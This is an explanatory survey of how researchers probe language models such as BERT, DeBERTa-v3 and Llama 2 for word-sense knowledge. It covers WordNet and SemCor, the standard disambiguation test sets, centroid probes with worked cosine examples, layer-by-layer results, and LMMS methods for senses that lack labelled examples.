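# Probing language models for word-sense and commonsense knowledge with WordNet and other sense inventories

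## Word senses, WordNet and the idea of a probe

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. Many English words have several meanings, and a program that predicts well has to behave differently when "bank" means the side of a river and when it means a lender. Researchers have therefore asked how far language models distinguish the meanings of words, and how much everyday knowledge they hold about the things those words name. They usually check the answers against a sense inventory, which is a fixed list of the meanings, or senses, of each word. The standard inventory for English is WordNet, a lexical database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. WordNet also records relations between concepts, such as the fact that a maple is a kind of tree, so researchers can use it to test everyday knowledge too.

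The noun "bank" has ten senses in Open English Wordnet, the community-run successor to Princeton's database. They include sloping land beside water, a financial institution, the building where it does business, a row of switches, a money box and the sideways tilt of an aircraft. Linguists call it homonymy when a form's meanings are unrelated, as with the riverside and the lender, and polysemy when they are related, as with the lender and its building. Polysemy often follows a pattern. "School" and "hospital", for example, also name both an organisation and its premises. A speaker who knows the pattern can apply it to a new word, but has to learn homonyms one by one.

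The difference matters for testing because related senses tend to appear in similar sentences. A nearby word such as "canoe" or "mortgage" quickly shows whether "bank" means a riverside or a lender. The lender and the building are harder to tell apart. Open English Wordnet illustrates the institution with "he cashed a check at the bank", which also fits the building, since people cash checks inside buildings. The database lists all ten senses together without marking which are related. The label "polysemous" doesn't separate related from unrelated senses either, because *wngloss*, the glossary in Princeton's WordNet manual, applies it to any word with more than one sense in a part of speech, including homonyms. A single test score can therefore combine results on very easy distinctions with results on very fine ones.

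### What a WordNet entry contains

Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993), in *Introduction to WordNet*, describe the vocabulary as a table with a column for each word form and a row for each meaning. A mark in a cell means that the form can express the meaning. A form with more than one mark in its column is ambiguous, and forms with marks in the same row are synonyms. An ordinary dictionary has an entry for each column, whereas WordNet has an entry for each row, called a synset, which groups the words that can express one concept.

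The synset for the lender has four members in Open English Wordnet (2024): "depository financial institution", "bank", "banking concern" and "banking company". Each member is a lemma, the base form under which the database files a word, so a search for "banks" leads to "bank". A sense pairs one lemma with one synset, so this synset accounts for four senses. The entry also has a gloss, or short definition, describing an institution that takes deposits and lends the money on, followed by two example sentences.

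Pointers connect the synset to others. One leads to its hypernym, the more general concept it is a kind of, and eleven lead to more specific kinds of bank. In *English noun*, a copy of these entries in the web dictionary onlineordbog.dk, the hypernym of "bank" is "financial institution" for the lender and "slope" for the riverside. Following hypernym pointers from any noun produces a chain of increasingly general concepts, and researchers turn the links of that chain into questions for a model.

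Every synset also has a lexicographer category. Princeton's editors sorted their work into forty-five files by part of speech and broad subject, and WordNet's *lexnames* lists them, including animals, foods, feelings and verbs of motion. The file number forms part of each sense's identifier. The sense of *bank* meaning a lender is bank%1:14:00, where 14 stands for groups of people or objects. The sense meaning the building is bank%1:06:00 in Open English Wordnet, where 06 stands for man-made objects. These two senses are closely related but fall into different categories, so a researcher who tests only for the category still tests the distinction between them.

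The glosses have a modest purpose. Miller and colleagues contrast a constructive theory of meaning, in which definitions hold enough information for a reader to build the concept, with a differential theory, in which symbols only have to distinguish concepts from each other. WordNet meets the differential standard. The synsets {board, plank} and {board, committee} are enough for a reader who knows English to tell the two main senses of "board" apart. Miller and colleagues write that such synsets "merely signify that the concepts exist".

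Most tests of language models still use WordNet 3.0, which dates from 2006, because the texts they depend on are labelled with its synsets. According to WordNet's *wnstats*, this version has 117,659 synsets and 206,941 senses for 155,287 words (a form that is both noun and verb counts twice). Only 26,896 of these words, about one in six, have more than one sense. Princeton no longer develops the database. Volunteers maintain Open English Wordnet instead and have published an edition every year since 2019. The 2024 edition has 161,705 words and 120,630 synsets. The latest edition on the project's *Downloads* page appeared on 31 December 2025 and moves proper nouns into a separate resource, Open English Namenet.

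### SemCor and the standard test sets

An inventory does not show which sense a word has in a given sentence, so somebody has to read the sentence and choose. The main English corpus labelled this way is SemCor, which the Princeton group built from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American writing that Brown University assembled in 1963–64. *A Semantic Concordance* (Miller, Leacock and colleagues, 1993) describes the procedure. The annotator went through a text word by word, and for each noun, verb, adjective or adverb, a program displayed all the WordNet senses for that part of speech. For "horse" in "The horse and men were saved", the annotator chose from a sawhorse, a chess piece, a gymnastic apparatus, heroin and the animal. If the right sense was missing, the annotator wrote a comment and a lexicographer revised WordNet. At that time, WordNet had the word and sense that annotators needed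 in a little over 96% of cases.

SemCor contains 352 texts with 226,036 labelled instances, according to *Word Sense Disambiguation* (Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli, 2017). In many of the texts the annotators labelled only the verbs. The labels cover 33,362 different senses, roughly 16% of those in WordNet 3.0. The annotators used WordNet 1.6, and a program later converted their labels to version 3.0, according to *SemCor*, a description of the data by the corpus-search service Sketch Engine.

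Researchers mostly use SemCor for training. For testing, they use smaller texts from a series of competitions in word sense disambiguation (WSD), the task of choosing which of the inventory's senses a word has in a given context. These are "all-words" tests, in which systems label the content words of running text instead of a few selected words. Until 2017 the results were hard to compare, because the competitions had used different WordNet versions and file formats and research groups had prepared the texts differently. Raganato and colleagues converted five test sets to one format and to WordNet 3.0. They accepted an automatic conversion of a label only where its confidence was 100% and checked the rest by hand. The labels checked by hand made up less than a tenth of the instances in each set they treated this way.

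| Test set | Labelled instances | Candidate senses per instance | Most-frequent-sense baseline (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2 | 2,282 | 5.4 | 65.6 |
| Senseval-3 | 1,850 | 6.8 | 66.0 |
| SemEval-2007 | 455 | 8.5 | 54.5 |
| SemEval-2013 (nouns only) | 1,644 | 4.9 | 63.8 |
| SemEval-2015 | 1,022 | 5.5 | 67.1 |
| All five together | 7,253 | 5.8 | 64.8 |

The scores in the table are F1 scores, in per cent. F1 combines precision P, the share of a system's answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of all test instances that the system answers correctly:

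F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a system answers 6,000 of the 7,253 instances and gets 4,500 right. Its precision is 75.0%, its recall is 62.0% and its F1 is 67.9%. F1 keeps a system from gaining much by answering only the easy cases. If a system answers every instance, precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy.

The most-frequent-sense baseline ignores the sentence and always gives a word the sense that occurs most often in SemCor. It scores 64.8 on the five sets together, which is high given an average of nearly six candidate senses, because most words have one dominant sense. On verbs, which average 10.4 candidates, it drops to 49.6. The best system that Raganato and colleagues tested reached 69.7 overall, only about five points above the baseline, and classifiers of that family chose the most common sense in over three quarters of instances. A score of 70 on these tests is therefore much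 less impressive than it sounds. The baseline also depends on what the corpus is about, as Miller and colleagues noticed in their first counts of sense frequencies, so it may be a poor guide in a specialised field.

### From one vector per word to one vector per use

Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Older methods such as word2vec give each word form a single vector, and training adjusts these vectors so that words used in similar contexts have similar ones. The vectors are static, meaning that "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. Training adjusts that vector each time the word occurs, whether the text is about rivers or loans, so it becomes a blend of the word's meanings, weighted toward the more common ones.

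Any method that reads only the static vector of "bank" must give the same answer each time, and the best fixed answer is the most common sense. Static vectors of the neighbouring words can still help to identify the sense, although the vector of the ambiguous word itself contributes nothing to the choice. In the 2017 comparison, a classifier's score rose from 68.4 to 69.6 when it used word2vec vectors in place of the surrounding words.

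Transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, produce a different vector for each use. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. At this stage "bank" still has one vector, apart from information about its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention assigns every token i a set of weights a(i,j) over the tokens j in its context. The weights add up to 1. The layer transforms the vectors of those tokens, forms their weighted sum and adds it to the vector of token i:

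new h(i) = h(i) + Σ a(i,j) · V h(j)

Here h(i) is the current vector of token i and V is a matrix that the model learned in training. (Real models compute several such sums in parallel and rescale the results.) A small network then processes each vector separately before the next layer begins. If "bank" is near "canoe", the model can add information from the vector for "canoe" to the vector for "bank", and after several layers the vectors for the two uses of "bank" may be far apart. A word's contextual embedding is the vector that a model computes for it in a particular sentence, and there is one at every layer. The smaller version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, has twelve layers and gives each token a vector of 768 numbers at each layer. A researcher has to decide which layer to use, or whether to average several, and what to do when the program has split a word into pieces.

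Models also differ in which surrounding words can affect a word's vector. BERT is a masked model, trained to restore hidden tokens. Its attention runs in both directions, so a word's vector can reflect the whole sentence. Left-to-right models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, are trained to predict the next token, and each token's vector can depend only on that token and those before it. In such a model the vector of "bank" in "The bank was muddy after the rain" is identical, at every layer, to its vector in "The bank was closed on Monday". No test that reads this vector can distinguish the two uses, however well the model handles the rest of the sentence. The problem is milder in one of Raganato and colleagues' test instances, the word "state" in "at both the federal and state government levels", because a left-to-right model has processed "federal", though not "government", when it reaches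 "state". Researchers can avoid the problem by reading the vector of a later token or by asking the model a question about the finished sentence, but differences between the two kinds of model may then partly reflect the different methods used to test them.

### What a probe is

A probe tests whether a given kind of information can be read from a frozen model, one whose parameters stay unchanged during the test. To probe for senses, a researcher runs SemCor through the model, stores the vector h of each labelled word and trains a small classifier to predict the word's sense label from h. A linear classifier, for example, learns a weight vector w(s) for every sense s and picks the candidate sense with the highest value of w(s) · h. The researcher then measures the classifier's F1 on texts not used in training. Other probes require no training. The researcher compares distances between vectors,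 or gives the model a cloze prompt, a sentence with a blank such as "A maple is a kind of ___", and checks which word the model ranks highest.

Probing is appealing because it lets researchers infer what a model learned in pretraining, its initial training on plain text without sense labels. Probing does not change the model, so if a probe can predict word senses from the model's vectors, the information must have come from pretraining. This inference can fail because of the representation, the probe or the sense inventory.

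Two vectors in a model's representation can differ for reasons unrelated to meaning. Attention mixes neighbouring words into the vector of "bank" even in a network with random weights, and a classifier may learn that traces of "river" go with one label. To credit pretraining, a researcher has to show that the trained model does better than an untrained one. Even then, the information in the vector may not affect the model's predictions. A poor result is also inconclusive, since another layer or token might have given a better one.

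The probe is itself trained on labelled data. A classifier that learns only the sense frequencies in SemCor already scores around 65, and none of that comes from the language model. A large classifier may learn to distinguish the senses from raw traces of context, in which case its score reflects the labels and its own capacity as much as the vectors. A very simple classifier can miss information that the vectors hold in a more complicated form.

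A probe's score measures agreement with choices that lexicographers and annotators made. If the intended meaning is not in the inventory, no answer is right, and if an annotator chose wrongly, the right answer counts as an error. The inventory may also separate senses that readers do not distinguish. McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond, who work on the successor to Princeton's WordNet, report that most user change requests are to merge synsets, and suggest that wordnets may split senses too much. Even a correct choice from a good inventory shows only that the model distinguishes the listed meanings, which is all that Miller and colleagues designed a synset to do. Finding out whether the model also knows facts about the things those meanings refer to, such as that planks float, takes a different kind of test.

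## Matching token vectors to sense vectors

The simplest way to probe a model for word senses is to average the vectors it computes for labelled uses of each sense, then check which average is closest to the vector of a new use. This requires no trained classifier. Loureiro, Rezaee and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, credit the idea to three research groups that developed it independently between 2016 and 2018. Those groups used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that processes text one word at a time, but the method works with any model that computes a separate vector for each use of a word.

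### From labelled examples to a choice of sense

Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, use the method in its plainest form. They run every labelled sentence through the frozen model and store the vector of the labelled word at one chosen layer. If the program has split the word into several tokens, they average the vectors of the pieces, so that each use has a single vector e. The average over all N training examples of a sense s is that sense's vector, or centroid:

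c(s) = (e1 + e2 + … + eN) / N

To label a new use, they compute its vector e at the same layer and compare it with the centroids of the senses that its lemma has in that part of speech. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The probe chooses the sense with the highest value:

chosen sense = argmax over s of c(s) · e / (‖c(s)‖ ‖e‖)

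The dot product c(s) · e multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The denominator contains their lengths.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model gives two riverside uses of "bank" the vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), and two financial uses the vectors (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6). The river centroid is then (0.8, 0.2) and the finance centroid is (0.3, 0.7). In a new sentence "bank" has the vector (0.7, 0.4). The two cosines are:

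river: (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4) / (√0.68 × √0.65) = 0.64 / 0.665 ≈ 0.96

finance: (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) / (√0.58 × √0.65) = 0.49 / 0.614 ≈ 0.80

The river sense wins. In angles, the new vector is about 16 degrees from the river centroid and 37 degrees from the finance centroid.

The length of e is the same for every sense, so dropping it from the formula doesn't change which sense scores highest. The remaining expression is the dot product of e with a rescaled centroid, which has the same form as the linear classifier w(s) · h. The centroid method is therefore a linear probe whose weights come directly from averaging rather than from training to reduce errors.

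The method also ignores how common each sense is. If a corpus had a thousand financial uses of "bank" and two riverside ones, each sense would still have one centroid. The probe therefore can't raise its score by learning sense frequencies, as a trained classifier can. Superficial traces of neighbouring words can still raise its score, so some researchers add control tasks with arbitrary labels. The method also needs several labelled examples of each sense, and most WordNet senses have none in SemCor.

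### Early results with BERT

In 2019, Wiedemann and colleagues and, separately, Loureiro and Jorge applied the method to BERT. According to Loureiro and colleagues, both groups got better results than systems trained specifically for WSD. Wiedemann and colleagues also plotted the vectors and found that different senses of an ambiguous word fell into separate regions for BERT but not for ELMo, an LSTM-based model. Coenen and colleagues published similar plots of BERT in the same year.

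These maps are suggestive, but they reduce hundreds of dimensions to two. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, warn that groups which look separate on such a map may not be separate in the full space. Coenen and colleagues also found a problem with the vectors themselves, which is that attention extends past the relevant context, so words that belong with a different sense can pull a vector toward that sense. Loureiro and colleagues later found an example in a sentence about "digit" in the sense of a numeral, which mentions that the word is also the anatomical term for fingers and toes. With one training example per sense, their probe assigned it the anatomical sense.

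BERT's training task doesn't refer to word senses, so Levine and colleagues (2020) trained a variant, SenseBERT, that also has to predict the hidden word's WordNet category. They tested it on Word-in-Context (WiC), in which a system decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. SenseBERT scored 72.1%, the larger version of BERT scored 69.6%, and people score about 80%. WordNet evidently added something that BERT hadn't learned from text, though the 2.5-point gain is modest. WiC's makers also built it from WordNet, so it may favour a model trained on WordNet's categories.

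On the five standard test sets, Loureiro and colleagues report an F1 of 72.2 for the smaller BERT and 73.5 for the larger one, using centroids from SemCor. ELMo scores 69.0 with the same method. For words that never occur in SemCor, the probe uses WordNet's most common sense. The larger BERT beats the most-frequent-sense baseline by almost nine points, about twice ELMo's lead. BERT's lead is larger on verbs (13.6 points) than on nouns (7.5), but its score is lower on verbs (63.2 against 75.1) because WordNet divides verb senses so finely. "Run" alone has 41 verb senses, twelve of them for some kind of motion.

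Loureiro and colleagues also rescored the same answers after merging senses in the same subject domain. The larger BERT's score rose to 82.8, which means about a third of its errors were confusions between senses in the same domain. The baseline's score rose even more, to 76.2, so BERT's lead shrank to under seven points.

### Results layer by layer

All these scores come from the sum of BERT's last four layers, a convention that researchers borrowed from another task. Teglia and colleagues tested every layer separately in four families of models. RoBERTa has the same training task as BERT, whereas ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 learn by replaced-token detection, in which a helper network swaps some tokens for plausible alternatives and the model classifies each token as original or replaced. All the models have twelve layers and bidirectional attention.

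They took the senses from WordNet, using SemCor, and from the Oxford Dictionary of English, using a collection of about 785,000 example sentences for 79,004 senses. They removed words with only one sense and senses with fewer than five examples, then built centroids from 80% of each collection and tested on the other 20%. The F1 scores follow, with the best layer in brackets.

| Model | SemCor, layer 1 | SemCor, best layer | SemCor, layer 12 | Oxford, layer 1 | Oxford, best layer | Oxford, layer 12 |
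|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (uncased) | 46.7 | 69.2 (10) | 67.9 | 71.3 | 88.7 (11) | 88.6 |
| BERT (cased) | 41.8 | 69.7 (10) | 68.1 | 65.5 | 88.1 (11) | 87.5 |
| RoBERTa | 49.1 | 69.7 (10) | 65.6 | 69.9 | 87.7 (11) | 86.5 |
| ELECTRA | 48.2 | 70.2 (9) | 67.0 | 69.3 | 86.6 (5) | 82.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 49.0 | 71.1 (7 and 8) | 55.2 | 72.8 | 90.5 (7) | 75.9 |

The choice of layer matters far more than the choice of model. On SemCor, the five models score within two points of each other at their best layers, but each model gains at least 20 points between layer 1 and its best layer. Much of the gain comes in the early layers. DeBERTa-v3 rises from 49.0 to 67.3 in its first three layers, as attention brings in information from the rest of the sentence.

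DeBERTa-v3 scores highest overall, but only if the researcher uses the right layer. Its score at the output layer is about 15 points below its peak on both inventories, and most of that drop comes after layer 11, where it still scores 68.0 on SemCor. A researcher who read only the output layer, as is common in classification work, would conclude that DeBERTa-v3 separates senses much worse than BERT. Requiring ten examples per sense instead of five changes little. DeBERTa-v3 then peaks at 71.5 on SemCor and 91.4 on Oxford, again in layers 7 and 8.

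Teglia and colleagues connect the position of the peak with the training task. BERT and RoBERTa predict hidden words at the output, so information about meaning stays useful through the last layer. A replaced-token detector only makes a yes-or-no prediction for each token, and its last layer may discard information that isn't useful for that prediction. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ELECTRA is also trained to detect replaced tokens and loses only three or four points between its peak and its output. Its peak also moves from layer 5 on Oxford to layer 9 on SemCor.

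They then tested whether the finding was useful in practice by cutting DeBERTa-v3 off after layer 7 and training the remaining layers, which were no longer frozen, on SemCor and WordNet's glosses. The shortened model scored 79.5 on the five standard test sets, the same as the full twelve-layer model, and took 22 hours to train instead of 38.

### Why Oxford senses are easier than WordNet senses

The same frozen model scores about 71 with one inventory and about 90 with the other. Teglia and colleagues examined the number of senses, the balance between common and rare senses, and the example sentences as possible causes.

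WordNet has a reputation for splitting meanings too finely, so the researchers expected its words to have more senses. After the filtering, however, ambiguous words averaged 2.82 senses in SemCor and 2.93 in Oxford. The researchers also suspected that the dominance of common senses in SemCor lowered its scores, because a rare sense with few examples might get an unreliable centroid. To test this, they repeated the experiment with exactly five examples per sense. DeBERTa-v3's best score barely changed on SemCor, at 70.9, and fell by about two points on Oxford, to 88.1, so most of the gap between the two remained.

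The remaining possible explanation was the sentences themselves. For each sense, Teglia and colleagues measured internal similarity, the average cosine between pairs of uses of that sense, and external similarity, the average cosine between its uses and those of the word's other senses. Disambiguation should be easy when internal similarity is high and external similarity is low. At layer 7 of DeBERTa-v3, internal and external similarity, multiplied by 100, are 69 and 18 for Oxford but 61 and 48 for SemCor. The gap is 51 points for Oxford and only 13 for SemCor, so SemCor's senses should be harder to tell apart.

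They attribute this mainly to the quality of the examples, since the dictionary's sentences may be less varied and less realistic than SemCor's. A dictionary example has to make one meaning clear, whereas a news writer assumes that readers can work out the meaning from the rest of the article. If this explanation is right, the Oxford score overstates how well the probe would do on ordinary text.

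The evidence doesn't rule out fine sense distinctions, though. Two inventories can both average three senses per word even if the senses in one are much closer in meaning, so counting senses won't detect the difference. SemCor's high external similarity would be expected if WordNet's senses were closer in meaning. A better test would label the same sentences with both inventories.

Oxford's external similarity is surprisingly low at layer 1, at 26 compared with 80 for SemCor. After one layer, a word's vectors should still be close to their shared starting vector, so different uses should be similar whatever the context. The difference between Oxford's internal and external similarity is also largest at layer 1, where the probe does worst. In SemCor, as expected, the difference rises and falls with F1, from 3 points at layer 1 to 13 at layer 7 and back to 3 at the output. Something besides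 the content of the sentences is probably lowering the Oxford figures, so the contrast between the two collections may be smaller than it looks.

### Coarse senses and small numbers of examples

To test how well the method works when senses are clearly distinct and examples are plentiful, Loureiro and colleagues built CoarseWSD-20, a dataset of twenty ambiguous nouns such as "apple", "crane", "java" and "seal". The senses come from Wikipedia, where each has its own page. If "crane" in an article links to the page on the bird, the link serves as the sense label. Two experts chose the words and, for each, two to five senses that people can easily tell apart. Four annotators then labelled 50 sentences per word. Their labels matched the links at least 96% of the time for eighteen of the words, and less often only for "bass" (90%) and "club" (86%).

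With centroids from the larger BERT, the probe labelled 95.8% of the test sentences correctly, which is close to human performance and well above the 66.5% of the most-frequent-sense baseline. A much simpler classifier, which averaged static vectors over the whole sentence, reached 93.8%. When the choice is between a fruit and a computer company, the other words in the sentence usually show which is meant, so a system hardly needs a contextual embedding of the ambiguous word.

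Contextual embeddings help most with rare senses, which have little effect on overall accuracy. In the test data for "pitcher", 2,806 sentences are about baseball players and 13 are about containers, so a system that always answers "baseball" is right 99.5% of the time. Loureiro and colleagues therefore also report macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each sense. On "pitcher", the always-baseball system has a macro F1 of 49.9, the static classifier 69.2 and the centroid probe 100. Over all twenty words, the static classifier averages 84.9 and the centroid probe 96.4. Part of this difference is due to the static classifier's bias toward common senses. Training it on equal numbers of examples per sense raised its macro F1 by 4.6 points, still about seven points below the centroid probe.

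The centroids work well with few examples, reaching a macro F1 of 94.4 with only 1% of the training data. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's own parameters to the task, was slightly more accurate than the centroids when it used all the data, at 97.5%. With 1% of the data, its macro F1 was only 74.2, and its F1 on each word's rarest sense was 52.1, compared with 91.6 for the centroids.

The centroid probe was nearly as accurate with three examples per sense as with thirty. For "crane", its accuracy was 86.4% with one example per sense, 94.7% with three and 96.8% with thirty. A single example is unreliable because the result depends heavily on which sentence is chosen. In three runs with different single examples, the smaller BERT mislabelled 15%, none and 27% of the machine uses of "crane" as the bird. Averaging over three sentences cancels much of what is peculiar to each. The five-example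 experiment on SemCor fits this pattern, so more examples of the senses already in the corpus would do little to improve the scores there.

Surrounding words can mislead the probe, as its remaining errors on CoarseWSD-20 show. With little training data, it tended to choose the numerical sense of "square" whenever a number was nearby, even in a sentence about a Roman square with two temples. Here the vector reflects the topic of the sentence more than the meaning of the word. Topic and meaning usually agree, so a probe with high accuracy may be relying on either.

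Results on homonyms are similar to those on CoarseWSD-20. Teglia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Proietti and colleagues in which pretrained models distinguished homonymous senses with up to 95% accuracy without fine-tuning. The gap between this and the score of about 71 on SemCor suggests that most errors on WordNet involve related senses. The comparison is rough because the tests use different words and sentences, but the rescored answers from the standard tests support the same conclusion.

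### Left-to-right models

In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) make a word's vector in a left-to-right model reflect the words that follow it. They give the model the sentence twice in a row and take the word's vector from the second copy, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence once. They tried this with Meta's 32-layer Llama 2 on the sentence pairs of WiC.

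WiC doesn't name the senses, so there are no centroids. Instead, Liu and colleagues compute the cosine between a word's two vectors and answer "same meaning" if it exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold for each layer on 638 pairs and test on 1,400 others. The vectors of many models occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated uses have high cosines. To correct for this, they standardise each dimension across the data, which spreads the vectors out and improved every result by 1.6 to 3.6 points. In the table, chance is 50%.

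| Model and input | Vector used | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, sentence once | the word | 11 | 63.6% |
| Llama 2, sentence twice | the word in the second copy | 8 | 68.1% |
| Llama 2, request for the word's meaning | the final colon | 21 | 72.7% |
| BERT (larger version) | the word | 22 | 71.0% |

Repeating the sentence raised Llama 2's score by 4.5 points, so a good part of its initial deficit came from missing context rather than a failure to learn. Verbs gained the most, from 58.7% to 65.6%. About a fifth of the verbs come first in their sentence, where a left-to-right model has no context. In the third test, Liu and colleagues quoted the sentence, added a prompt like "'bank' means in one word:", and used the colon's vector. This gave the best score, slightly above BERT's.

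The best layers also differ. BERT's accuracy peaks near the output, while the word's own vector in Llama 2 is most informative in the lower layers and then gets worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training task. BERT's output at each position predicts the word in that position, but Llama 2's predicts the next word, so its upper layers replace information about the current word with information about what follows. To check this, they tested the vector of the token just before the repeated word. It became a better guide to the repeated word's meaning in higher layers, because those layers help predict that word.

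Newer models show a similar pattern. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B layer by layer. For both homonyms and words with related senses, the vectors of the two uses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then partly converged. The next-word predictions for the two uses, however, differed most at the final layer. Two vectors from late layers can therefore have a high cosine similarity and still lead to quite different continuations, so low separation near the output doesn't mean the model has lost the distinction.

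*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) covers both kinds of model with one cosine-based score, which is lower when a model separates senses more strongly. Counting layers from zero, BERT reaches 0.21 at layer 11 and GPT-2 only 0.29, which the paper presents as an advantage for models with two-way attention. The larger models make that contrast less clear, because LLaMA-2-13B reaches 0.26 at layer 10, about the same as ELECTRA's best of 0.25. Both then separate senses less strongly, with LLaMA-2-13B's score rising to 0.48 by layer 20 and ELECTRA's to 0.54 at its last layer, so this late decline is not limited to left-to-right models. By this score, GPT-2 separates senses best at its last layer, whereas Scott and colleagues find the widest separation in the middle. The best layer evidently depends on the measure and the test words as well as the model, so researchers can't carry a layer number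 over from one study to another.

All of these models have downloadable weights. The method needs a model's internal vectors, so outside researchers can't apply it to systems they can reach only through a chat window.

### Clusters and human judgements of similarity

A centroid probe starts from labels, so it can succeed even if the uses of a word form no visible groups. If two senses occupy neighbouring halves of one continuous cloud, their centroids will still differ, and most uses will be closer to the centroid of their own sense. Findings conflict on whether the senses would emerge without labels. Teglia and colleagues cite work by Tripodi (2021) in which uses of the same sense were similar enough to cluster easily. According to Marques and colleagues, Mosolova and colleagues (2025) found that no fully unsupervised method did better on SemCor data than putting all uses of a word into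 a single group.

One reason is that vectors also differ in ways that no inventory records. When Loureiro and colleagues mapped the uses of "spring", the season formed two clusters, one of them for the spring of a particular year, as in "spring 2005". A clustering program that separated the two would score lower when evaluated against WordNet or Wikipedia, even though the distinction reflects a real regularity in how people use the word. Marques and colleagues propose to avoid inventories by comparing uses from different subject areas, such as "current" in physics, economics and geography. Their method replaces the lexicographer's judgement with the assumption that topic and sense coincide. The errors on "square" suggest that this assumption is risky.

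Sense vectors can also be compared with human judgements of similarity, which come in degrees, unlike WordNet's division into senses. Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020) asked people to arrange the WordNet senses of a word on a screen, with related senses near each other. The distances on the screen correlated with the distances between sense vectors from BERT. Homonyms such as the two kinds of "bat" were also further apart in BERT than related senses such as "chicken" the animal and "chicken" the meat. So the vectors contain information about how senses are related that WordNet's list lacks. Loureiro and colleagues caution, citing Haber and Poesio (2020), that the agreement is weaker for fine distinctions.

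Trott and Bergen (2021) compared individual uses instead of whole senses. People rated how related a word's meanings were in each of 672 pairs of short sentences, covering 112 English words. Cosine distances from BERT and ELMo correlated with the ratings, but they systematically underestimated the similarity of two uses of the same sense and overestimated the similarity of unrelated homonyms. One would expect this if a vector mixes meaning with other features of the sentence. Readers judging a word's meaning disregard the many other differences between two sentences about money that contain "bank", and the spelling shared by two unrelated uses of "bat".

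Riviere, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2025) made a similar comparison with Spanish nouns and a range of BERT-type models in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*. The sentences in each pair were nearly identical, which limited the influence of topic. Distances between the vectors accounted for some of the variation in people's ratings, but they matched those ratings less closely than people's ratings matched each other.

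## Covering senses that have no labelled examples

SemCor has labelled uses for only 16% of WordNet's senses, so most senses have no centroid. This gap is hard to see in the standard test scores because they include answers from the most-common-sense fallback, which are not evidence about the language model. Without the fallback, the larger BERT's F1 drops from 73.5 to 68.9.

The fallback also doesn't help when SemCor has examples of one sense of a word but not of another, and the probe can never choose the missing sense. In *With More Contexts Comes Better Performance*, Scarlini, Pasini and Navigli (2020) counted 1,139 instances in the five standard test sets, about one in six, whose correct sense has no example in SemCor.

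Loureiro and Jorge (2019), in *Language Modelling Makes Sense*, gave every WordNet sense a vector. Their method, LMMS, starts from the SemCor centroids. For senses without a centroid, it averages over larger and larger groups of related senses until every sense has a vector.

### Filling the gaps from WordNet

A sense without labelled examples first gets the average vector of its synonyms, the other senses in its synset. For instance, if "bank" is the only member of the lender synset with labelled uses, "banking company" gets the same vector as "bank". If no synonym has a vector, the sense gets the average vector of the synsets that share its hypernym. If none of those has a vector either, it gets the average for its whole lexicographer category, such as all animals. Each step can use vectors from the step before.

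| Vectors available | Share of WordNet's senses | BERT (F1) | ELMo (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemCor centroids | 16.11% | 68.9 | 63.0 |
| + average of synonyms | 26.97% | 70.0 | 63.9 |
| + average under the same hypernym | 74.70% | 73.0 | 67.2 |
| + average of the category | 100% | 73.8 | 68.1 |

The hypernym step supplies vectors for almost half of all senses. It uses only the direct hypernym, so a quarter of the senses are left with just a category average.

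The rodent sense of "mouse" can serve as an example, again with invented vectors of two numbers. Suppose SemCor had labelled uses of the computer device, with the centroid (0.2, 0.8), but none of the animal. "Mouse" is the only word in the animal's synset, so there is no synonym to copy from. Its hypernym is "rodent". If the other rodents with vectors are "rat" at (0.7, 0.3) and "squirrel" at (0.9, 0.1), the missing sense gets their average:

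((0.7, 0.3) + (0.9, 0.1)) / 2 = (0.8, 0.2)

In a sentence about a cat, the model gives "mouse" the vector (0.6, 0.3). Its cosine with the inferred animal vector is 0.54 / 0.553 ≈ 0.98, and its cosine with the device vector is 0.36 / 0.553 ≈ 0.65. The probe therefore chooses the animal sense, although it had no labelled examples of that sense.

Every other rodent that reaches the hypernym step gets the same vector, (0.8, 0.2). This is harmless when the words differ, because "hamster" is never a candidate for "mouse". But if two senses of one word get the same vector, the probe can't distinguish them. For example, all the motion senses of "run" that reached the category step would have the same vector. Loureiro and Camacho-Collados (2020), in *Don't Neglect the Obvious*, found that only 22% of the vectors produced this way are unique.

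### How much of the gain comes from the model

Covering the senses that have no labelled examples raised BERT's F1 by 4.9 points and ELMo's by 5.1, although BERT's vectors separate senses much better. The gain therefore probably depends little on the quality of the model's vectors.

Much of the gain from filling the gaps comes from words that have only one sense. Before the gaps were filled, BERT's precision was 72.4% and its recall 65.7%. Dividing recall by precision gives the share of instances that the probe answered, about 91%, so it gave no answer for roughly 670 of the 7,253. Scarlini and colleagues count only 222 instances of ambiguous words that are absent from SemCor. The other 450 or so must therefore be words with a single sense in WordNet. The probe gets such a word right once the word has any vector, because there is no other candidate. Filling the gaps added about 590 correct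 answers, so around three-quarters of them required no disambiguation. The most-common-sense fallback also gets these words right, which helps to explain why the complete set of vectors beats it by only 0.3 points (73.8 against 73.5).

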